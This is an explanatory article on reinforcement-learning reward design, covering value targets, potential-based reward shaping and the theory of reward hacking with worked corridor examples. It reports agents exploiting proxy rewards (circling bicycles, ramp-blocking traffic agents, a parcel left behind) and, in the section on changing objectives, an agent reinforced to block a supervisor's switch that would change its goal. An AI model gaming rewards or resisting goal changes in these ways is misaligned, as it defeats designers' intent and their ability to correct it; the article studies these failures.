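# How reward design and the choice of value target affect whether learned policies follow the intended objective

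## Rewards, values and learning targets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each step and changes its behaviour to increase the total, without being shown the correct action. Engineers have used the method for game playing, robot control and recommendation systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds a recent use, the later training stages of large language models.

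The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, produced by a rule that the designer writes. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not the reward expresses it. Training uses only numbers, so whether the trained agent achieves the intended objective depends on the reward rule and on the value targets, which the learning algorithm computes from rewards and the agent's own predictions. Designers can change either one, and may need to when the intended objective changes partway through.

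### The formal model

Most of the theory uses a model called the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each move from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

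A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there on, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The next reward counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, but distant rewards count almost as much as near ones as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the total discounted reward, or return, finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

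Value functions predict return. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy, which is easy to forget because the notation often omits it.

### A corridor with four cells

A very small example lets us compute all of these quantities by hand. Four cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right on each step, except that moving left in cell 0 leaves it there. The move into cell 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

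Under the policy that always moves right, the next reward from cell 2 is 10, so V(2) = 10. From cell 1 the rewards are 0 and then 10, so V(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From cell 0 they are 0, 0 and 10, so V(0) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Cell 3 has value 0 because the agent receives the 10 for moving into it, and the episode then ends with no further rewards.

Once V(1) is known, V(0) is 0 + 0.9 × 9. In general, each state's value equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a property called Bellman consistency. The same step gives the Q values. The Q value for a left move is the value of going left once and then walking right to the exit. The last column shows the values for a different policy, which moves left or right with equal probability at every step.

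| Cell | V, always right | Q, move right | Q, move left | V, coin-flip policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 4.29 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | 5.24 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 7.36 |

The coin-flip policy earns the same 10 in the end, but later, and its values are lower only because of the delay.

### How value estimates train a policy

In a problem of any size nobody can fill in such a table, and the agent has to estimate values from experience. It does this by moving each estimate some fraction of the way towards a value target. One possible target is the return that the agent went on to collect, which it knows only when the episode is over. The common alternative is available after a single step. A bootstrapped target adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the state the agent has reached:

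target = r + γV(next state)

Suppose the agent stands in cell 1, moves right, receives 0 and lands in cell 2, which it currently values at 10. The target for cell 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the estimate for cell 2 had been 5, the target would have been 4.5. A bootstrapped target passes on any error in the next cell's estimate, and showing when repeated updates converge to the right values requires a separate argument.

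The temporal-difference (TD) error is the target minus the current estimate, r + γV(next state) − V(current state). A positive TD error means the step turned out better than estimated.

Actor-critic methods use that gap to update two parts of the learner, an actor (the policy) and a critic (which estimates values). *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the TD error as the feedback the actor uses to improve. In a simple version, one round of learning goes as follows.

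1. The actor picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a next state.
2. The critic's estimates give a bootstrapped target and a TD error.
3. The algorithm moves the critic's estimate for the old state towards the target.
4. The algorithm makes the chosen action more probable in that state if the TD error was positive, and less probable if it was negative.

Suppose the actor starts with the coin-flip policy and the critic has learned that policy's values correctly. In cell 1, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 7.36 − 5.24, or about +1.38, for a move right and 0 + 0.9 × 4.29 − 5.24, or about −1.38, for a move left. Training therefore strengthens the move right and weakens the move left. Both moves give zero reward, so the difference comes entirely from the value estimates. In cells 0 and 1, the reward of 10 affects the actor only through the critic, because it enters the TD error directly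 only on the move right from cell 2.

### Four things that can come apart

The designer hopes that the reward expresses the intended objective, that the value estimates predict the reward correctly, and that the policy's behaviour follows those estimates. Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

A proxy reward stands in for the intended objective, and a policy can maximize it without meeting that objective. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of a soccer robot meant to score goals. Goals are rare, so the designer also rewards the robot for reaching the ball. If the rewards for touching the ball add up to more than the reward for a goal, the robot can learn to jitter against the ball and never try to score. In the corridor, suppose the designer wants the agent to carry a parcel to cell 3, but the reward depends only on the agent's position.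 An agent that leaves the parcel in cell 0 and walks to the exit still receives the full reward of 10. Its value estimates can be exact and its policy optimal for this reward, even though the parcel is still in cell 0.

Leaving something out of the formula has the same effect. If the designer wants a fast exit but sets γ to 1, every policy that eventually reaches cell 3 has a return of 10, no matter how many steps it takes.

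The value estimate can also be wrong even when the reward is good. Suppose the critic has correct values for the policy that always moves right, except that it puts cell 0 at 12 instead of 8.1. The learning signal for a left move from cell 1 is then 0 + 0.9 × 12 − 9 = +1.8, so training reinforces moving away from the exit. More visits to cell 0 would lower the estimate, but until then the actor learns from the wrong value.

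Finally, behaviour can lag behind correct estimates. The coin-flip policy's critic already ranks right above left in every cell, but the actor still goes left half the time. Learners also deliberately take some random actions to learn what they lead to. And a neural network outputs an action even in states that training never covered, where no reward has corrected it.

Good behaviour does not show that the links are sound, either. If the parcel stays bolted to the robot throughout training, "reach cell 3" and "deliver the parcel" give the same reward at every step. Scores from those runs therefore cannot distinguish the two objectives, which differ only once the parcel is unbolted.

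Designers sometimes deliberately train an agent on a reward that differs from the objective. In reward shaping, they add an auxiliary reward to the task reward to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma explains that the agent trains on the sum of the two but is evaluated on the task reward alone. Some tasks have no separate task reward, so performance is assessed using something outside the training signal, such as human judgement or an evaluator not used in training.

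### Three ways an objective can change

An objective may also move. It matters a good deal what moves it, and when.

*The designer revises the reward* between training runs or during a pause in one. Suppose that after a first run the designer decides that the agent should stop in cell 2, and moves the reward of 10 and the end of the episode there. The correct values for cells 0 and 1 become 9 and 10, but a critic carried over from the first run starts at 8.1 and 9. Many actor-critic learners also keep past steps, including their rewards, in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) describes this arrangement. After a revision, the rewards in the buffer still follow the old rule unless someone recomputes them.

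The reward can change during training while the intended objective stays the same. Parr gives the example of a trainer who wants a dog to fetch slippers and rewards it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Parr doubts whether such constant adjustment is practical, or even desirable, with robots and algorithms.

*The agent is told a new goal.* Here the reward rule stays the same and one of its inputs changes. The rule might be "give a reward of 10 for reaching the named cell". The policy and the value function also receive the name, which makes them goal-conditioned. An agent in cell 1 should then move right when the name is "cell 3" and left when it is "cell 0". Bahrpeyma makes a related distinction between revising a reward rule during training and evaluating a fixed rule on a changing input, and notes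 that methods of the second kind can look adaptive although nobody has altered the rule. This distinction does not address whether the agent influences the change.

*The goal changes during an episode, and the agent can influence the change.* For example, a supervisor might have a switch beside the corridor that moves the reward from cell 3 to cell 0, and the agent might have an extra action that blocks the switch. Including the current goal in the state shows the formal difference from a goal that the agent is merely told. If the agent's actions don't affect the probability of the next goal, goal changes are outside its control. If they do, a goal update (any change, by people or events, in the objective the agent is to pursue) is an outcome that the agent can cause or prevent. Expected return may depend on whether the update happens, so the procedure that reinforces walking towards the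 exit can also reinforce blocking the switch.

All three can occur in a single system. A warehouse robot might get a new reward rule with each software release, get a new destination with each order, and work beside a person who can redirect it mid-route if the robot stays within reach.

### What a designer can alter

Most of what a designer can adjust appears in the TD error, and the most obvious part is the reward, r. Bahrpeyma groups methods for changing the reward by whether they add a term to the original task reward, replace it with another signal, or reassign it across time steps or goals. Another group of methods leaves the reward unchanged and adapts some other part of the learner.

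A designer can correct the value target, the number towards which the critic moves, without changing any reward, for instance at the one step where a goal changes. Adding 2 to a one-step target has the same effect on that update as adding 2 to the reward. But changing the reward also changes every return and score computed from it, while changing the target affects only value learning and whatever the actor takes from the learned values.

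The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards influence how training reinforces an action. A designer can shorten it by lowering γ or by cutting off the sum of rewards after a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0 in the corridor, cell 2 keeps its value of 10 and cells 0 and 1 drop to 0, so an agent's values give it no reason to prefer right to left in either of those cells.

The designer also chooses the inputs to the policy and the value function. An agent that does not receive the name of the goal cannot respond when the name changes, whatever the reward. In the parcel example, even if the corrected reward rule rewards only delivery, the value function assigns the same value to an agent in cell 2 with or without the parcel, unless its input state includes whether the agent is carrying it.

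## Adding rewards without changing the best policy

An added reward can change which policy receives the most reward overall. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

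The same fault can occur in the corridor from the previous section. The exit still gives a reward of 10 and γ is still 0.9, but the designer adds a bonus of 2 for each entry into cell 1 to encourage progress. An agent that walks straight to the exit gets 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. An agent that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 forever gets 2 on every other step, which adds up to 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53, so an agent trained perfectly on this reward never leaves.

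With a bonus of b, looping is worth b/0.19 and going straight is worth b + 8.1. The two are equal at b = 1.9, so any larger bonus makes looping the best policy. Calculating this threshold requires knowing the exit reward, the discount factor and the layout of the corridor. The designer rarely knows all of this in a task of realistic size, and trial and error is a poor substitute because an agent may take a long time to discover the loop.

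### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no such calculation. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following amount to the reward for each move:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A method called potential-based shaping adds rewards that provably don't change which policies are optimal.

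The proof is mostly a matter of writing out the sum. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions change its return by

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The same happens to Φ(s₂), and to every state in between. After N steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

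γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as γᴺ does, provided Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to zero at the end, so the first term is also zero. In both cases, the added rewards change the return by −Φ(first state), which is fixed before the agent acts. This change is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

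Klassen's slides give a second proof, using Bellman consistency. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the optimal Q values and rearranging gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task. The shaped value of an action is therefore its original value minus Φ(s), and since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action does not change. The same identity holds for any policy, so a policy falls short of optimal by the same amount in both tasks. This is reassuring because training rarely reaches the optimum.

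The designer can repair the corridor by setting Φ(1) to 2/0.9, or about 2.22, and Φ to zero everywhere else. Entering cell 1 gives a reward of 0.9 × 2.22 = 2, as before, but leaving it in either direction now gives −2.22. A loop from cell 0 gives 2 and then, one step later, −2.22, which is worth −2 after discounting, so the loop's total is zero. Going straight is worth 8.1 again.

The table lists the total reward for each move under the faulty bonus, the repair, and a third choice in which Φ equals each state's value under the best policy.

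| Move | Bonus of 2 for entering cell 1 | Φ(1) = 2.22 | Φ = best values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, left (stays in 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −2.22 | −1.71 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | −2.22 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 2 | −1.9 |
| 2 to exit | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees that no policy can raise its discounted total by going round a loop. Single moves around the loop can still earn shaping reward, as the move from 0 to 1 does here. Bahrpeyma points out that people therefore overstate the theorem when they say, as they sometimes do, that it guarantees a loop earns no shaping reward.

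### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, but many bonuses that are not potential-based still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 1 for entering cell 1 is not potential-based, because the agent gains it on entering and loses nothing on leaving. But the bonus is below the threshold of 1.9, so going straight remains the best policy.

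This bonus is harmless because the exit reward is large enough. If the designer later cut the exit reward from 10 to 5, looping would be worth 1/0.19 = 5.26 and going straight 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, so the bonus of 1 would make looping the best policy. Any added reward without the potential form may change the best policy in this way unless the designer assumes something more about the task. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is the other change that preserves the best policy without such an assumption.

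A designer who does know the task has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising, for each task, the full set of reward changes that preserve its optimal policies. That set includes the bonus of 1 in the original corridor.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem permits any potential, including a useless one. Ng and colleagues suggested approximating the value of each state under the best policy. The last column of the table shows why. With that potential every correct move pays 0 and every mistake costs something at once, so an agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. (The safe addition is the discounted difference in values. Paying the value itself on every step, which confuses value with reward, would teach the agent to hover near the exit.)

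A designer who already knew the best values would not need to train anything, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues estimated one for a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, there was no discounting, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An attempt to move toward the goal therefore gains about 0.8 of a cell on average, so they divided the remaining distance along the grid lines by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. They also tried half that potential.

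In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues multiplied an estimate of the steps needed to go straight to the goal by a fraction that fell as the agent completed subgoals. They report that potentials of these two kinds can reduce learning time substantially. Both tests used small grid worlds where a person could write a decent estimate in one line, which is the easiest case for the method.

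### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a learner that keeps its Q values in a table can get the same effect as potential-based shaping more simply, by starting the table at Φ. Bahrpeyma states the result exactly by comparing two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with every Q value at zero, while the other receives the ordinary reward and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. If both go through the same experience, their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s).

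The reason is visible in a single update. The shaped learner's TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and "max" picks the best action there. The other learner's table holds Q + Φ in place of Q. Its error is r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)], which is the same expression in a different order. Both learners make the same correction, so the gap between the tables never changes.

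They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q values within a state, since adding Φ(s) to every action's value doesn't change the differences between them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, list three common rules that do this: greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional random actions, and softmax, which turns differences in value into probabilities. A rule that depends on the absolute size of the values would break the equivalence. Using a neural network may also break it, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and Bahrpeyma advises against assuming that the result carries over.

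In the corridor, the designer could start both Q values in cell 1 at 2.22 instead of adding the shaping reward. I find this the easiest way to see why shaping is safe. A starting guess affects what the agent tries first, but enough experience overwrites it. Adding a guess to the value target during training has different consequences.

### Where the guarantee fails

The most common mistake is to assign a nonzero potential to a state where the episode ends. Suppose cell 0 has a side door that ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, and the designer has assigned a potential of 10 to the state behind it and zero to every other state. Taking the door at once gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is more than the 8.1 for walking to the proper exit. The potential of 10 would normally be subtracted when the agent left that state, but the episode ends before that can happen.

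Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to the term γᴺΦ(last state) in the sum. The agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so the term can favour one policy over another. In his example, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the agent choose the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

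The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ had earlier proposed making the last shaping reward zero instead, but he explains that this leaves a term from the state just before the end, which can cause the same problem. His zero-potential rule also covers episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. The state where such an episode stops counts as an end state for that episode, but it can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

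The discount factor in the shaping reward also has to match the learner's, as Devlin and Kudenko note. If the shaping reward omits γ and is just Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), the rewards for entering and leaving a state cancel only before the learner discounts the later one. With Φ(1) = 20 in the corridor, entering cell 1 adds 20, and leaving it one step later subtracts 20, or 18 after discounting. Each loop therefore gains 2, so looping is worth 10.53 and going straight 10.1, the same numbers as with the original faulty bonus.

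A potential can satisfy every condition for leaving the best policy unchanged and still slow learning down. Suppose a designer puts a potential of 20 on cell 0, the cell furthest from the exit. By Wiewiora's result, this is equivalent to starting both Q values there at 20. Suppose also that the agent has already learned that moving right from cell 0 is worth 8.1, but its estimate for moving left, into the wall, is still 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, each bump against the wall lowers that estimate by 1%, so a greedy agent walks into the wall 90 times before the estimate falls below 8.1 and it moves right.

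Some learning algorithms need a potential that does not underestimate the value of any state. R-max, for example, explores by assuming that any action it has not tried often enough leads to a state of the highest possible value. Grześ cites a result that shaping preserves this optimistic exploration when each state's potential is at least as high as its true best value, but the result gives no such guarantee for lower potentials.

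There is less theory about when shaping helps than about when it is safe. Bahrpeyma describes an analysis by Laud and DeJong based on the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task. He also cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked with neural networks. In theory, such a constant doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but it does change the individual rewards. With γ = 0.9, for example, raising every potential by 10 subtracts 1 from each step's reward.

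The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. But it can change which equilibrium the agents reach because it affects what they explore, so their final joint behaviour may differ with and without shaping, as Devlin and Kudenko point out.

### Potentials that change during training

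Because good potentials are hard to write by hand, researchers have tried to have the agent build them as it learns. The original proof assumes that Φ stays fixed, and some researchers believed that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. They let the potential depend on time and define the shaping reward as

F = γΦ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(current state, time of arrival here)

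When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward subtracts the potential that the state had when the agent arrived. The same number therefore enters the sum twice with opposite signs and cancels, as before. If the subtraction used the latest potential instead, an agent could gain 4.5 by entering cell 1 when its potential was 5, then lose only 0.9 after discounting by leaving once the potential had dropped to 1.

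Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with random potentials that never stabilised, which is a severe test of safety but not a test of usefulness. They also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential changes, because initial values set before training cannot reflect later changes. For a single agent, the resulting differences in behaviour are temporary under the usual conditions for convergence.

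#### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People usually give advice by saying which actions to reward, not by giving a number for each state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method for converting any such advice into shaping rewards. The agent learns a second value function, trained on the advice with its sign reversed, and uses it as a potential over states and actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as this potential started at zero.

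Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the claim is false. It fails because, when the potential depends on the action, the remainder after the cancellation can differ between actions in the same state and so change which action looks best. The remainder is zero at the start of training, when the potential is zero, but the potential then changes.

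Following the method to its end makes the problem plain. Once the second value function has settled, Bellman consistency gives

Φ(current) = −advice + γΦ(next)

and so γΦ(next) − Φ(current) equals the advice. The shaping reward has become the advice itself. If the advice is "2 for every entry into cell 1", the agent ends up with exactly the bonus that makes looping the best policy.

Nobody had noticed this because the original experiments used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated two of them. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the advice rewarded moves right and down, and the agent learned faster than one without advice. Advice also helped an agent learn faster to balance a pole on a cart. Good advice favours the same policy as the task reward, so these tests cannot show whether the agent would still learn the best policy for the task if the two conflicted.

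They then derived a correction that stops the method from changing the best policy, but found that the corrected version no longer sped up learning. Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading. However, someone has to choose the schedule for reducing the bias. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) observe in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that PIES preserves the best policy by removing the advice for part of training, so any benefit has to come before then.

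Forbes and colleagues study rewards for novelty or surprise, which encourage exploration but can leave an agent stuck watching a screen of random images because it never learns to predict the next one. Their method, Generalized Reward Matching, gives the agent such a reward and subtracts it before the episode ends, scaled up to offset the discounting. The corridor repair does this over one step, giving a reward of 2 on entering cell 1 and subtracting 2/0.9 = 2.22 on the next move. In two small test environments, the method kept the agent from settling on a poor policy, and training was sometimes faster. It requires that each novelty reward not depend on the agent's later actions.

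#### Using the agent's own value estimates

If the ideal potential is each state's value, the agent's current estimate of that value is a natural substitute. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses that estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. The potential improves as the estimate does, and the designer has only η to tune.

They proved that when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), repeated updates converge for a learner that stores its values in a table. These values settle at the ordinary optimal values divided by 1 + η, so the best action in each state stays the same. In the corridor, where γ = 0.9, the upper limit on η is 0.053.

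Their main experiments went far outside that range. They trained agents on 40 Atari video games with γ = 0.99, where the limit is about 0.005, but used values of η from 0.5 to 10. They compared these agents with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates Q values with a neural network. Each game had five runs per setting, of 10 million steps each. With the best non-zero η for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in 5, but fell in 6. The median score across games, where 100% is human performance, rose from 45% to 60%.

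Those per-game results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six settings using the same runs that they report. The source of the gain is also unclear. They show that for a simple value learner, their shaping has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. DQN is more complicated, but a comparison with a retuned learning rate would help show whether the gain comes from the shaping itself or from a change in the effective learning rate. The convergence proof does not cover the Atari runs, so the evidence that the method works there is purely experimental.

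### Stored experience, learned critics and rescaled rewards

The proofs cover the task itself, but modern training systems add components, such as replay buffers, that can disturb the cancellation. Suppose the potential of cell 1 was 2.22 when the agent stored its moves and has since risen to 5. If the system recomputes the potential of the state entered but keeps the recorded potential of the state left, entering cell 1 now adds 4.5 to the reward, while leaving it still subtracts 2.22. A replayed loop then has a discounted net gain of 2.5, which exceeds the 1.9 needed to make looping the best policy.

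Bahrpeyma distinguishes this mismatch from recomputing both terms with the current potential. Recomputing them gives a valid fixed-potential task at every moment, though the task changes whenever the potential does. All of these tasks have the same best policy, but their correct shaped values differ, so the critic has to keep relearning them.

A changing potential is harder to handle when the critic is trained on bootstrapped targets, because those targets contain both the potential and the critic's own out-of-date estimates. The theorem on changing potentials does not establish how a neural network behaves under those conditions. DQN keeps a slowly updated copy of its network to stabilise the targets. Adamczyk and colleagues found that the rapidly changing network supplied a much better potential than this copy, contrary to their expectations.

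Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the components under which a guarantee has to hold. Many systems divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Dividing everything by one fixed number is harmless, but a divisor that changes between two steps can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling. If the divisor is 1 when the agent enters cell 1 but 2 when it leaves, the agent receives 2 and then loses only 1.11. Adding the shaping reward after scaling the task reward avoids this particular problem.

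### A test on a humanoid robot

Most experiments with potential-based shaping have used grid worlds or other systems with few variables. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot, a much larger problem. Training converged only marginally faster with the potential-based version, but its reward terms were significantly more robust to scaling, meaning that changing their size did less damage.

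The corridor example gives a reason to expect this. Doubling the entry bonus from 1 to 2 crosses the threshold, so the original best policy is no longer optimal. A potential can be scaled by any amount without changing the best policy, because the result is still a valid potential. For an engineer balancing a dozen reward terms, that may matter more than speed, since it removes one way for a badly chosen weight to spoil the result. A large potential can still slow training, as the 90 bumps against the wall showed.

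### A wrong reward stays wrong

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the designer's original reward. In the earlier parcel example, the agent earned the full reward whether or not it brought the parcel. Suppose picking up the parcel in cell 0 takes one step. An agent that ignores the parcel earns 8.1, and an agent that delivers it arrives one step later and earns 7.29.

The designer might try to fix this with a potential of 5 for every state in which the agent holds the parcel. Picking it up then adds 4.5 to the reward. Each of the next two steps subtracts 0.5, because the potential is discounted, and the final move into the exit subtracts 5, because the end state must have potential zero. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero. The return is still 7.29 for delivering the parcel and 8.1 for leaving it behind, so a perfectly trained agent still leaves it behind.

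A bonus of 2 for arriving with the parcel, with nothing subtracted later, would work, since delivery would then be worth 0.729 × 12 = 8.75. But it works by changing the best policy, so the shaping theorem doesn't protect against a badly chosen bonus.

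## Rewards that pay for a proxy or for a means to the goal

An agent that walks to the exit and leaves the parcel behind is reward hacking, meaning that it earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The flaw is easy to see in this case because the reward ignores the parcel altogether. Most proxy rewards capture much of the intended objective, and it is harder to tell whether what they omit will matter.

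Theoretical work on this question compares the proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward, which expresses the intended objective exactly. A designer who could write down the true reward would train on it, so it appears mainly in proofs and in test environments where researchers know the right answer.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

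In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is safe if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, because one more rewarded room always makes up for losing the unrewarded one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward.

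The safe case is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 under both rewards. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The first policy therefore ranks higher under the proxy, even though the second is better under the true reward.

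Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any task with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping preserves the ranking, but a proxy that omits part of the intended reward usually doesn't.

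The reason is that expected return is linear in visit counts. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state times the discounted number of times the policy takes it there. If two reward functions really differ, some small change in these counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A stochastic policy can make such a change by shifting its probabilities slightly, as the robot did when it gave up a tenth of an attic for a whole kitchen. Deterministic policies can change the counts only in jumps, which may be too large to reveal the disagreement.

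Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in policy. But with a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

This theorem is strong, but it relies on a strict definition. It shows that a bad pair of policies exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a dishwashing reward that gives no credit for solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must either prevent hacking by limiting which policies the agent can reach or how hard it optimises, or avoid optimising a reward at all.

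### Proxies that break under optimisation

If almost every proxy is hackable under a definition, that definition cannot separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead judges a proxy against a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

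One of their test environments is a traffic simulator in which the agent controls a few cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. An agent trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

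The correlation broke because the agent moved to situations that normal driving almost never produces. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy, and they prove how much this buys:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are measured in standard deviations of improvement over the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the agent's policy and the base policy visit each combination of state and action. If the agent keeps to combinations that made up half of the base policy's visits, and visits each twice as often, χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the agent keeps to a fifth, visiting each combination five times as often, χ² is 4 and the lower bound falls to −0.375, which does not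 rule out a policy worse than the base policy.

The bound also requires that the agent never do anything the base policy never did. Suppose the base policy in the corridor always picks up the parcel first. The position reward and the delivery reward then agree on every step, so they correlate perfectly. But the bound does not cover an agent that leaves the parcel behind, because the base policy never did that.

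Many systems already penalise changes from a base policy, but they usually measure only the KL divergence between the action probabilities in each state. Small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the base policy took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each approach.

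| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
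| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

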